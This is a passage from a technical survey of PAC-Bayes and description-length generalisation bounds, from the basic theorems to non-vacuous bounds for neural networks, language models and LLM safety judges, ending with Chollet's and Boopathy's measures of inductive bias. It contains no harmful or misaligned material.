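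Langford also shows that the Occam bound is sometimes tight. For any prior, there is a learning problem on which the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², so improving it requires further information about the problem. Overlap between hypotheses is one useful kind of information. If every hypothesis in the list were the same function under a different name, there would be no real selection, but the union bound would still add a chance of failure for each one.

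### From one hypothesis to a distribution

In the late 1990s David McAllester proved bounds for a learner that returns a distribution Q and draws a hypothesis from it for each prediction. Let ê(Q) and e(Q) be the averages of ê(h) and e(h) under Q. The second average is the Gibbs risk, the expected test error of a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. The modern theorem uses the divergence between two biased coins,

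kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

and holds for any prior P that does not depend on the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(ê(Q)‖e(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

The proof has four steps.

1. **Change of measure.** For any function f of the hypothesis, E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp f]. To see why, let P_f be the distribution proportional to P(h) exp f(h). Expanding the definition gives KL(Q‖P_f) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[exp f], and a divergence is never negative. Now choose f(h) = n kl(ê(h)‖e(h)).
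2. **Moment bound.** For a fixed h, the number of training errors k follows a binomial distribution. Averaging exp f(h) over training sets makes the unknown e(h) cancel, leaving Σₖ C(n, k)(k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k). Each of the n + 1 terms is a probability, so the sum is at most n + 1, which is the value Langford uses. Andreas Maurer lowered the limit to 2√n. Since P does not depend on the data, the same limit holds for the average of E_P[exp f] over training sets.
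3. **Markov's inequality.** A non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, E_P[exp f] ≤ 2√n/δ.
4. **Convexity.** Steps 1 and 3 limit the average of n kl(ê(h)‖e(h)) under Q. Because kl is convex, kl(ê(Q)‖e(Q)) is no larger than the average of the separate divergences. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

The event in step 3 depends on the prior but not on the posterior Q, so when it occurs, the inequality holds for every Q at once. The learner may therefore choose Q after seeing the data.

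The sum in step 2 appeared earlier as the denominator of the NML code for coin tosses, where it was 13.2 for n = 100. Its logarithm is the regret of that code, applied here to the record of which predictions were right. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis from a countable set, KL(Q‖P) equals L(h) ln 2, and the theorem reduces to a version of the Occam bound with this small regret term added.

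### The McAllester, Langford–Seeger–Maurer and Catoni forms

The theorem above is the Langford–Seeger–Maurer form. It limits e(Q) only implicitly. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns it into the square-root form associated with McAllester:

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n )

*Machine Learning* gives another relaxation, which works better when errors are rare. Writing B for the right-hand side of the Langford–Seeger–Maurer theorem, it is

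e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √(2ê(Q)B) + 2B

Olivier Catoni's form has a parameter λ > 0, which the analyst must set in advance:

e(Q) ≤ {1 − exp[−(λ/n)ê(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n]} / [1 − exp(−λ/n)]

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) shows that these forms follow from a single theorem, in whose proof any convex function can replace kl. The choice of function matters a good deal in practice. The table uses 60,000 examples and 95% confidence.

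| Training error | KL, nats | Square-root | Rare-error relaxation | Binary KL | Catoni, λ = 2n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.204 | 0.167 | 0.080 | 0.093 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 0.085 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| 0.02 | 5,000 | 0.224 | 0.245 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 0.40 | 5,000 | 0.604 | 0.825 | 0.603 | 0.678 |

The binary KL bound is never looser than either of its relaxations. The square-root bound is nearly as tight when the training error and the bound lie on either side of one half, where Pinsker's inequality loses little. The choice matters for networks that interpolate, because at zero training error the binary KL bound shrinks as 1/n and the square-root bound only as 1/√n.

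Catoni's form lacks the ln(2√n) term, so with the right λ it can be slightly tighter than the binary KL form. A poor λ makes it looser, as the second and fourth rows show. Alquier describes how to choose λ using the data by listing some values beforehand and applying the union bound to them. Using twelve values adds a term of ln 12, or 2.5 nats. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) instead uses the binary KL form to derive a version that holds for all λ at once. This version includes the ln(2√n) term, which is at most 6.2 nats here.

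A better convex function could improve the bound only slightly. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) shows that, on average over training sets, no choice of function gives a tighter bound than the binary KL bound with its ln(2√n) term removed. The paper calls this bound conjectured because it does not prove that the bound is valid. In the third row of the table, removing the term would lower the result by only 0.0001.

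### Computing the bound

For a network with d weights, a common prior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, centred on a starting point w₀ with standard deviation σ. The analyst may choose σ after training from a list written down before training. A list of 100 values adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the complexity term.

For fixed λ, the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to P(h) exp(−λê(h)), minimises Catoni's bound. Sampling from it is hard for large networks, so practitioners often use another set of bell curves instead, with centre m and width s, and adjust m and s to make the bound small.

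ê(Q) is the average training error over infinitely many networks, so the analyst estimates it by drawing some networks from Q and testing each on the training set. This estimate needs its own confidence limit. Suppose the drawn networks have an average training error of 0.02, and the analyst reserves 0.01 of the 0.05 failure probability for this step. A binary KL limit that assumes nothing about how the networks' errors vary puts ê(Q) below 0.037 after 1,000 draws and below 0.0214 after 100,000.

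**Compute the divergence.** For bell curves of equal width in every direction, the formula given by Alquier, shifted to a prior centred on w₀, is

KL(Q‖P) = ‖m − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)[s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1]

The first part of the divergence comes from moving the centre and the second from narrowing the distribution. If the network works only when every weight is accurate to a tenth of the prior's width, narrowing adds 1.8 nats per weight, so 5,000 nats is enough for fewer than 2,800 weights. If the network still works when the weights vary by nine-tenths of the prior's width, 5,000 nats is enough for about 480,000. The divergence grows without limit as s approaches zero, so under a continuous prior the theorem gives no useful bound for a distribution concentrated on one exact setting of the weights.

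**Invert the bound.** Take n = 60,000, ê(Q) = 0.02, KL(Q‖P) = 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, treating the training error as exactly known. The logarithmic term is ln(2√60,000/0.05) = 9.19, so

B = (5,000 + 9.19)/60,000 = 0.0835

The bound is the largest q for which kl(0.02‖q) ≤ 0.0835. No simple formula gives q, but kl(0.02‖q) increases with q above 0.02, so a computer can find it by bisection. The divergence is 0.0832 at q = 0.134 and 0.0841 at q = 0.135, so the Gibbs risk is at most about 0.134. The square-root form gives a bound of 0.02 + √(0.0835/2) = 0.224.

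Using the sampling limits on ê(Q), the binary KL bound is 0.166 after 1,000 draws and 0.137 after 100,000. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% matters much less, since it adds 3.9 nats to more than 5,000. A bound of 0.05 with the same training error would require a posterior with a divergence of at most about 720 nats.

A held-out test set would give a much tighter bound. If one fixed network made errors on 2% of 10,000 fresh examples, the same kind of calculation without the KL term would bound its test error at 2.4%. The PAC-Bayes bound here is more than five times as large, although PAC-Bayes can use every example for training.

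### What the bound certifies

The 0.134 bound applies to a predictor that draws a new network from Q for every input. It does not automatically apply to the network at the centre of Q, which is usually the one people deploy.

Alquier proves a bound for a single hypothesis h drawn from Q. It replaces the KL divergence with ln[Q(h)/P(h)], whose average over Q is the KL divergence. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw. If Q and P are Gaussians of the same width and the KL divergence is 5,000 nats, ln[Q(h)/P(h)] has a standard deviation of 100 nats, so a single draw usually gives nearly the same bound. The guarantee still applies to a randomly perturbed network. The analyst must also choose the rule for constructing Q in advance, whereas the main theorem covers all posteriors simultaneously.

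Averaging the predictions is another way to remove the randomness. For a convex loss such as squared error, the averaged predictor's loss is no greater than the average loss of the individual predictors, so the bound also holds for the averaged predictor. Classification error is not convex, so this argument doesn't apply to a majority vote. However, a majority vote can be wrong on an input only if predictors with at least half of Q's weight are wrong on it, so its error is at most twice the Gibbs risk, or 0.27 in the worked example.

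For linear classifiers, the majority vote and the fixed classifier can coincide. Langford takes a standard bell-curve prior over weight vectors and shifts it by a distance μ in the direction of the learned vector w. The divergence between the shifted distribution and the prior is μ²/2, however many inputs there are. If γ is the cosine of the angle between w and an example, taken as positive when w classifies the example correctly, a random draw from the shifted distribution misclassifies the example with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μγ. At μ = 100, where the divergence is 5,000 nats, this probability is 2.3% for γ = 0.02 and less than one in a million for γ = 0.05. The majority vote always agrees with w, so doubling the Gibbs bound gives a guarantee for w itself. Deep networks don't have this property in general.

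### The PAC-MDL bound

Blum and Langford (2003), in *PAC-MDL Bounds*, start from the number of bits needed to send labels to someone who already has the inputs. They draw m + n labelled examples and split them at random into m for training and n for testing. Alice and Bob both have all m + n inputs. Alice sends a string σ from which Bob computes a label for every input, and some of these labels may be wrong. A string of L bits has prior P(σ) = 2^(−L). The prior may depend on the inputs but not on the labels or the split.

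Suppose that a string leads to a errors in training and b in testing. The string determines its labelling without reference to the split, so the split merely scatters a + b errors at random. The probability that at least b of them land in the test set is

Bucket(m, n, a, b) = Σ_{t=b}^{a+b} C(n, t) C(m, a + b − t) / C(m + n, a + b)

Yang and colleagues state the theorem in full: with probability at least 1 − δ, every string σ makes no more test errors than the largest b for which this probability is at least P(σ)δ. The proof is again a weighted union bound.

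With equal halves and no training errors, the probability that all b errors fall in the test half is at most 2^(−b). At 95% confidence, a labelling encoded in L bits therefore makes at most L + 4 test errors. The intervals on a line described earlier can label 20,000 distinct points in 200,010,001 ways, so naming one labelling takes 27.6 bits. An interval that fits 10,000 training points perfectly then makes at most 31 mistakes on the other 10,000. Bounds based on the VC dimension are a special case of this argument, because the code only has to name one of the labellings that the growth function counts. *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, Langford's summary of this work, lists PAC-Bayes, Occam and sample compression bounds among the others that the framework unifies.

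PAC-MDL leaves the choice of code open, and a bad choice can make the bound useless. Yang and colleagues use PAC-MDL to connect prequential regret to test error. Their prior over networks depends on which inputs were used for training, so for deterministic learners they include the split in the message, which adds log₂ C(m + n, m) bits. If a labelling is right on all m training examples and wrong on all n test examples, a random split would produce that result with probability exactly 1/C(m + n, m). With the split in the message, the bound can't exclude an event of that probability, so it allows 100% test error however small the regret is. Any training errors loosen it further. The evidence that regret tracks generalisation therefore has to come from their experiments.

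### What the KL term records about inductive bias

Unlike the VC dimension, KL(Q‖P) depends on the distribution Q that the learner chose after seeing the data. *Machine Learning* splits it into the average of ln(1/P(h)) under Q, minus the entropy of Q. The average is small when the prior P gives high probability to the hypotheses that are likely under Q. The entropy reduces the total when Q is spread over hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

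If Q and P have the same width in the worked example, the whole 5,000 nats comes from the distance between their centres. Moving the prior's centre halfway towards the posterior's, by training on another data set, would reduce the divergence to 1,250 nats and the bound to 0.063. The posterior and its training error would stay the same. The KL divergence would fall because the prior's inductive bias suited the data better.

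Random labels are the opposite case. With ten equally likely classes, every predictor has a test error of 0.9. For a posterior with a training error of 0.02 on 60,000 such labels, the theorem can hold only if the divergence is at least 129,600 nats. This is 187,000 bits, close to the 199,000 bits required to send the labels with a uniform code. For any prior chosen in advance, the probability that some posterior with this training error has a smaller divergence is at most 0.05.

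The KL term has to be interpreted together with the training error. A learner that ignores the data and returns Q = P has a KL of zero, however badly its prior suits the task. The term also depends on the prior the analyst chose, which may not match the inductive bias of the training procedure. For instance, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent arrangements. Under a prior that treats the units alike, a posterior concentrated around one arrangement can have a KL up to ln 100!, or about 364 nats, higher than a posterior spread over all of them, although both make the same predictions on average.

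## Obtaining informative PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks

For a network that makes no training errors, the binary KL bound on the error rate is below one half only if the complexity term is less than ln 2 nats, or one bit, per training example. A fully connected network for small images, with one hidden layer of 600 units, has about 471,000 weights. If the prior treats all settings of its 32-bit weights as equally likely, specifying one setting takes 15 million bits. With 55,000 training images, the complexity term must be less than 55,000 bits, or 0.12 bits per weight.

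A Gaussian prior helps only if the network tolerates imprecise weights. If every weight must be accurate to a tenth of the prior's width, narrowing the distribution adds about 850,000 nats to the KL divergence, more than 20 times the limit for a nonvacuous bound given the amount of data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that bounds based on the VC dimension are also vacuous on MNIST once the first layer has 72 hidden units.

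### Optimising a noisy posterior

The first remedy is to search for a posterior that is broad in most weights. Langford and Caruana did this in 2001 for networks with two hidden units by testing how far each weight could move before the training error rose. In a large network, changing a single weight often has no visible effect, so Dziugaite and Roy adjusted all the weights together. Their task was to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 training images.

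1. Draw random initial weights w₀ and train the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) until it makes almost no training errors.
2. Centre the prior on w₀, with one variance for all weights, taken from a list written down beforehand. The divergence then charges for how far training moved the weights, and not for their distance from zero.
3. Centre the posterior on the trained weights and give each weight its own variance. Use gradient descent to reduce the loss of randomly perturbed networks plus the square-root complexity term. (A smooth loss stands in for classification error, which has no useful gradient.)
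4. Draw 150,000 networks from the finished posterior, measure their average training error and invert the binary KL bound.

For the 600-unit network, the divergence was 5,144 nats, about 0.01 nats per weight, and the error bound was 16.1%. The noisy networks had a test error of 3.4%, compared with 1.8% for the original SGD-trained network. Using two hidden layers of 1,200 units increased the number of weights fivefold, to 2.4 million, but the divergence rose by only two-thirds and the bound was 22.3%. With random labels, the bound was vacuous because the divergence was 201,131 nats, or 290,000 bits, far more than the 55,000 bits needed to list the labels.

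These were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. But they were about five times the true error, whereas a bound computed from held-out images would have been around 3%.

### Learning the prior on part of the data

Training the prior on some of the data can move its centre closer to the posterior's. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained a network on half of the MNIST training set and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then trained the posterior on all 60,000 images. They computed the bound from errors on only the 30,000 images not used to train the prior, so the prior is independent of the sample to which the theorem is applied.

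They also changed the training objective, because the square-root term is loose when errors are rare. They used the inequality kl(p̂‖p) ≥ (p − p̂)²/(2p), which is tighter than Pinsker's whenever the true error is below one quarter.

On all ten digits, a fully connected network with a random prior had a bound of 31.6% and a test error of 9.2%. A learned prior reduced the divergence from roughly 8,300 nats to 30, the bound to 2.8% and the test error to 2.0%. A convolutional network had a bound of 1.55% and a test error of 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with about 13 million weights had a bound of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%, using 35,000 images to learn the prior and 15,000 to compute the bound. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) found similarly tight bounds across six data sets and attributed their tightness to the learned priors.

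However, the posteriors hardly moved from the priors. For the fully connected network, the prior's central network already had a test error of 2.02%, the same as the final noisy predictor. If it also misclassified 2.02% of the 30,000 reserved images, an ordinary held-out bound would put its test error below 2.24%, which is tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound of 2.8%. The same calculation for the convolutional network gives a held-out bound of 1.2%, compared with a PAC-Bayes bound of 1.55%.

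When the posterior did improve on the prior, the bound got worse. For a 9-layer CIFAR-10 network with half the data used for the prior, the prior network's test error was 25.2%. One objective moved the posterior about 90 nats from the prior, giving a test error of 25.4% and a bound of 29.0%. Another moved it about 1,500 nats and cut the test error to 23.1%, but the bound rose to 37.3%.

### Compressing the network

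The third remedy is to keep the prior independent of all the training data and look for a network with a very short description. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*.

1. Use a fixed random seed to generate initial weights θ₀ and a matrix P with D rows and d columns, where D is the number of weights and d is much smaller. Train only the d numbers w in θ = θ₀ + Pw.
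2. Round each of the d numbers to one of L values, and keep training so that the network adapts to the rounding.
3. Encode the result. If H is the entropy of the rounded values in bits, this takes at most ⌈dH⌉ + 2 bits for the numbers and L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) bits for the table of values and their frequencies. Add a few bits for every setting picked by looking at the results, such as d itself.
4. Give each network h a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is its Kolmogorov complexity. A description of l bits limits the divergence to l ln 2 + 2 ln l nats. Put this and the rounded network's training error into Catoni's bound.

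For example, 1,000 numbers rounded to seven equally common values take 2,992 bits. Their best network for MNIST, a version of the small convolutional network LeNet-5, is about the same size, at 0.38 kilobytes. Its error bound was 11.6%, compared with 46% for an earlier compression method by Zhou and colleagues. Replacing the random subspace with pruning, which deletes weights, gave a bound of 47.9%. A small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 took 1.2 kilobytes and had a bound of 58.2%. The bounds for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were 94.6% and 93.5%, only slightly better than guessing.

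*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares published bounds and lists a test error of about 1% for LeNet-5, but gives no test error for the CIFAR-10 network. The 1% figure probably describes an ordinary, uncompressed LeNet-5. Assuming a nearly optimal λ, the bounds and description lengths imply that the compressed networks had training errors of about 4% on MNIST and 32% on CIFAR-10, so compression reduced accuracy considerably.

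| Method | Network and task | Examples in the bound | Bound | Test error | Certified predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Fully connected, two-class MNIST | 55,000 | 16.1% | 3.4% | Noisy network |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, random prior | Fully connected, MNIST | 60,000 | 31.6% | 9.2% | Noisy network |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, learned prior | Fully connected, MNIST | 30,000 | 2.8% | 2.0% | Noisy network |
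| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, learned prior | 15-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 16.7% | 14.8% | Noisy network |
| Lotfi and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | 60,000 | 11.6% | About 1% uncompressed | Compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 58.2% | – | Compressed network |

These results date from 2017 to 2022. The comparison is fair only between rows of the table whose priors used no training labels, although the learned priors look far better. When Lotfi and colleagues reran the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a random prior, they got an error bound of 89.9%, compared with 90% error for random guessing. Using learned priors of their own, they lowered their bounds to 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

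### Token-level bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. Their usual loss, the cross-entropy of the next token (a word or a piece of one), has no upper limit. Tokens in the same document also aren't independent examples.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and a partly different group counted each document as one sample and bounded the loss by smoothing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, smoothing replaces the model's probability p with

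p′ = (1 − α)p + α/V

so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α) bits. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.01, the limit is 22.3 bits per token, and uniform guessing costs 15.6. The group obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with nearly a billion weights, but only by compressing them so severely that they wrote poor text.

A second paper from 2024, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counts each token as a sample. The difference between the loss on a token and its expected value given all the previous tokens averages zero, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Sums of such differences (martingales) obey inequalities much like Hoeffding's. Since a training set has far more tokens than documents, the bound can stay non-vacuous with a much longer description of the model. Ordinary rounding of the weights after training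 was enough to get a non-vacuous bound for LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights. However, the bound only limits the expected loss on newly drawn next tokens after the contexts in the training set, and doesn't cover new documents.

Finzi and colleagues, in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), studied how generalisation bounds change as models grow. A compute-optimal model has the size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, which in practice means about 20 training tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, describing the model takes 0.2 bits per training token, whatever its size. A Hoeffding-style bound with a loss range of 22.3 bits would then allow a gap of 5.9 bits per token between training and expected loss, and this gap would stay the same if the model and the data grew in proportion.

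Their bound therefore depends mainly on the variance of the loss, which is much smaller than its range would suggest. It still uses smoothing and counts tokens. Along the compute-optimal path, larger models have a lower loss variance and lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to a given number of bits, so the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks with scale. The 2022 bounds for image models instead favoured smaller networks, although larger ones usually generalise better.

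### Bounds for language-model judges

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the classification error and Brier loss of models that judge whether another model's output is safe. Each sample is a prompt and a response with a safety label. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the 0-or-1 label. Both losses already lie between 0 and 1, so no smoothing is necessary.

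The judges are existing safety models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning keeps these weights frozen and learns a small adaptor, and the description covers only the adaptor. The smallest adaptor for an 8-billion-weight judge has one number in each of 32 layers, rounded to 2 bits, and a 16-bit scale shared by all of them, which comes to 80 bits plus a few bits of overhead. Lamb and colleagues compare such adaptors with LoRA, a standard method that trains far more numbers. LoRA's descriptions run from 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest benchmark, and its bounds were vacuous in every case.

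The results for the judge Qwen3Guard 8B show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Examples | Bound on error | Test error, small adaptor | Test error, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

On BeaverTails the bound is less than one percentage point above the test error. Here the bound covers the very judge that someone would deploy, without added noise or further compression. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to accept a somewhat less accurate judge, however, because LoRA had the lower test error for all five judges on all four benchmarks. (The LoRA figures are slightly flattering, since the paper reports the LoRA setting with the lowest test error.)

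Lamb and colleagues also find that shorter adaptors almost always get tighter bounds, and argue that this shows how the complexity of an adaptation affects generalisation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because description length is an input to the bound, so the two would be correlated even if length had no effect on the error. In the comparison with LoRA, shorter adaptors had higher test error.

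The frozen judge serves as a prior learned on other data, and with only 80 bits of adaptation, nearly all of the ability must come from it. The theorem allows this as long as the judge's earlier training did not include the certification examples, and Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap. The guarantee also stops applying if the supervised model, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts changes.

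Held-out data is again a simple alternative. The PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter than held-out bounds when very few examples were reserved, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. But the held-out bounds were tighter once around 10% of the data was reserved on the two small benchmarks (79 examples on Egida), or about 1% on Aegis.

### What a tight bound explains

Lotfi and colleagues argue that bounds with learned priors explain almost nothing about generalisation, because such a bound accounts only for the step from prior to posterior. As the divergence between the two approaches zero, the bound becomes an ordinary test on held-out data, and all the learning has happened in training the prior. To check this, they applied Hoeffding's inequality to the prior network alone. The resulting bound was competitive with the published data-dependent bounds, and sometimes better.

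The description length from a prequential code counts the bits needed to encode every label, including the labels that trained the early networks. A PAC-Bayes bound with a learned prior leaves out the labels used to learn the prior. On MNIST these are 30,000 labels, which take up to 99,700 bits to encode with a uniform code. The bound can't show why a network trained on those labels classifies other digits correctly, which a measure of inductive bias should capture.

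Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues aim instead for what they call self-certified learning, in which one procedure learns from all the data and also returns a valid guarantee, so that nobody has to set examples aside for testing or for choosing settings. In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST, runs with smaller bounds tended to have smaller test errors, and the researchers used the bound to choose settings from then on. This is a good defence of the bounds as guarantees, but it doesn't answer the objection about explanation, and on MNIST the reserved half of the data did little to improve the predictor.

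Bounds whose priors use no training data are better candidates for explaining generalisation, because they account for everything the network learned from the labels. Lotfi and colleagues support this with experiments on CIFAR-10, where a convolutional network compresses further than a fully connected one with the same number of weights and gets a better bound. Shuffling the pixels removes the spatial structure that convolutions exploit, and the convolutional network then gets the worse bound. Shuffling the labels raises both error bounds to 100%. These changes are all in the direction that the usual account of convolutional bias predicts.

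A bound of 58.2% establishes that a compressed CIFAR-10 network does better than guessing, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks make errors on about 5% of images. The looseness of the bounds also weakens the paper's conclusion that the biases of SGD are not necessary for understanding generalisation. That conclusion is based on MNIST bounds of 11.55% for networks trained by SGD and 11.20% for networks trained on the full data set at every step. The two kinds of network could easily differ by a percentage point in test error and still satisfy those bounds. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their work is only a beginning, and that they show that compressible networks generalise but not that networks which generalise must be compressible.

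The certified predictor is noisy and may not resemble the one people use. Dziugaite and Roy argue that the SGD solution lies well inside the region their posterior covers, so the bound shows that SGD ended up in a large volume of weight settings, nearly all of which work. They leave open whether SGD always finds such regions. Removing the noise usually helps, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it. With a random prior on MNIST, the network at the centre of the posterior of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a test error of 5.6%, against 9.2% for the noisy version.

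Göring and colleagues suggest why weight noise lowers accuracy so much. When they added a small amount to the weights of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 67%, but classifying each image by its nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer still gave 84%. The final layer was the fragile part, which loosens a bound based on weight noise even if the features that layer uses are good.

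Their own bound covers the deployed network and has no complexity term. They split the training set into five parts and train five networks, each without one part. On each omitted part, they measure the nearest-neighbour classifier's error rate and how often it disagrees with the network trained without that part. They then use unlabelled images to measure how often that network disagrees with the deployed one. The deployed network can err only if the nearest-neighbour classifier errs or one of the two disagreements occurs, so the sum of the three rates, with allowances for sampling, bounds its error rate. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the bound was 12.4% and the test error was 4.3%.

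This method adds a step to a held-out test without giving a stronger guarantee, because testing each of the five networks directly on its omitted part would give a bound at least as tight. Göring and colleagues defend the extra step as a way to diagnose errors, because the bound's separate terms show whether they come from the features, the final layer or unstable training. They do not explain why SGD finds good features, and a bound without a prior cannot measure how strongly the learner favoured those features.

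## Defining inductive bias by how rare good hypotheses are among those that fit the data

The specification measure counts the bits a learner needs, beyond the training data, to find a hypothesis that generalises. It describes a task, meaning a target and a training set within a chosen hypothesis space, and does not assume a particular learner.

### Chollet's generalisation difficulty

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) contains an early version of this definition, based on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet wanted to judge AI systems by how efficiently they acquire new skills, because enough built-in knowledge or training data can produce high skill at any task known in advance. A fair comparison must therefore give more credit for tasks that require generalising further beyond their training examples.

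Write H(s) for the Kolmogorov complexity of s, and H(s | t) for the length of the shortest program that prints s when it receives t as input. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the evaluation, and TrainSol the shortest program that performs optimally on the training examples. The generalisation difficulty of the task is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

This is close to 0 if TrainSol already works in the evaluation, and close to 1 if TrainSol is no help in writing Sol. (Chollet's text calls GD the fraction of the solution that TrainSol explains, but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained.)

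Chollet gives an example with two training points on a line, −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest programs that fits them returns "true" whenever x is positive. A test point at −0.1 is labelled true, so this program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest program for past data may discard information that new situations require. One test point can't show that the longer program is better in general, though, because the short program would have been right if the label at −0.1 had been false.

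Chollet also defines a "developer-aware" difficulty, which adds the system's initial state to the input in the numerator. Suppose describing Sol takes 1,000 bits from scratch, 600 bits given TrainSol, and 150 bits given both TrainSol and the untrained system. The original difficulty is 0.6 and the developer-aware difficulty is 0.15. The system's built-in knowledge accounts for the 450-bit reduction.

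Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that the ratio depends heavily on the programming language, because changing the language can add a large constant to both the numerator and the denominator. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both, it is nearly 1. Fixing one language would remove this ambiguity, but Gurevich points out that no computable function approximates Kolmogorov complexity to within any fixed error, so the formula is more useful as inspiration than as something to calculate.

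### From program lengths to probabilities

Boopathy and colleagues keep Chollet's idea but replace program lengths with a probability. They write each hypothesis as f(x; θ), where θ is a list of parameters, and draw θ uniformly from the hypothesis space. Let e(θ, q) be the average loss of a hypothesis on the training set and e(θ, p) its average loss on the test distribution. The specification measure is

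Ĩ(ε) = −log₂ P( e(θ, p) ≤ ε | e(θ, q) = 0 )

If one interpolating hypothesis in 1,024 has a test error of ε or less, the measure is 10 bits. A designer who narrows the interpolating hypotheses down to the good ones has supplied those 10 bits, whether through the architecture, the optimiser or anything else. This measure starts from every hypothesis that fits the training data and weights them equally, whereas Chollet's formula starts from the shortest program that fits, which already favours simplicity.

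The general definition allows some training error, but Boopathy and colleagues set it to zero in their calculations. This excludes hypotheses that get a few training examples wrong and still do well on new ones. The exclusion matters most when the training labels are noisy. Some of the models they assess, such as linear classifiers, probably don't fit their training data exactly.

*How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) derives an exact formula for the fraction in a few simple models, for cases where the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension. All but an exponentially small fraction of interpolators perform close to one typical level, so specifying one that does noticeably better takes a number of bits roughly proportional to the dimension. Nobody has such a formula for realistic image tasks, so Boopathy and colleagues prove an upper bound.

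### An upper bound from distance to the true function

Suppose the hypothesis space contains the true function, f*(x) = f(x; θ*). The theorem compares the hypotheses that generalise with those whose parameters lie close to θ*. It involves three quantities:

- L_ℓ limits how fast the loss rises as a prediction moves. The loss must depend only on the difference between the prediction and the correct output, as squared error does.
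- L_f limits how fast the gap between two hypotheses changes from one input to another. For any inputs x₁ and x₂, the gap between f(x; θ) and f*(x) changes by at most L_f × d(x₁, x₂) × d(θ, θ*), where d is distance.
- W(p, q) is the Wasserstein distance between the test and training distributions. If one distribution were a pile of sand, this would be the smallest average distance the sand would have to travel to form the other.

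The bound is

Ĩ(ε) ≤ −log₂ P( d(θ, θ*) ≤ ε / (L_ℓ L_f W(p, q)) | e(θ, q) = 0 )

The proof shows that an interpolating hypothesis near θ* can't go far wrong between training points.

1. Take a test input x₁ and a training input x₂. The deviation of the hypothesis from the truth at x₁ differs from its deviation at x₂ by at most L_f d(x₁, x₂) d(θ, θ*).
2. The loss at x₁ therefore exceeds the loss at x₂ by at most L_ℓ L_f d(x₁, x₂) d(θ, θ*).
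3. Pair up test and training inputs and average over the pairs. The best pairing has an average distance of W(p, q), so e(θ, p) ≤ e(θ, q) + L_ℓ L_f W(p, q) d(θ, θ*).
4. For an interpolating hypothesis, e(θ, q) is zero. Its test error is then at most ε whenever d(θ, θ*) is at most ε / (L_ℓ L_f W(p, q)).
5. Every interpolating hypothesis within that distance generalises, so the probability of generalising is at least the probability of lying within it. Taking minus the logarithm reverses the inequality.

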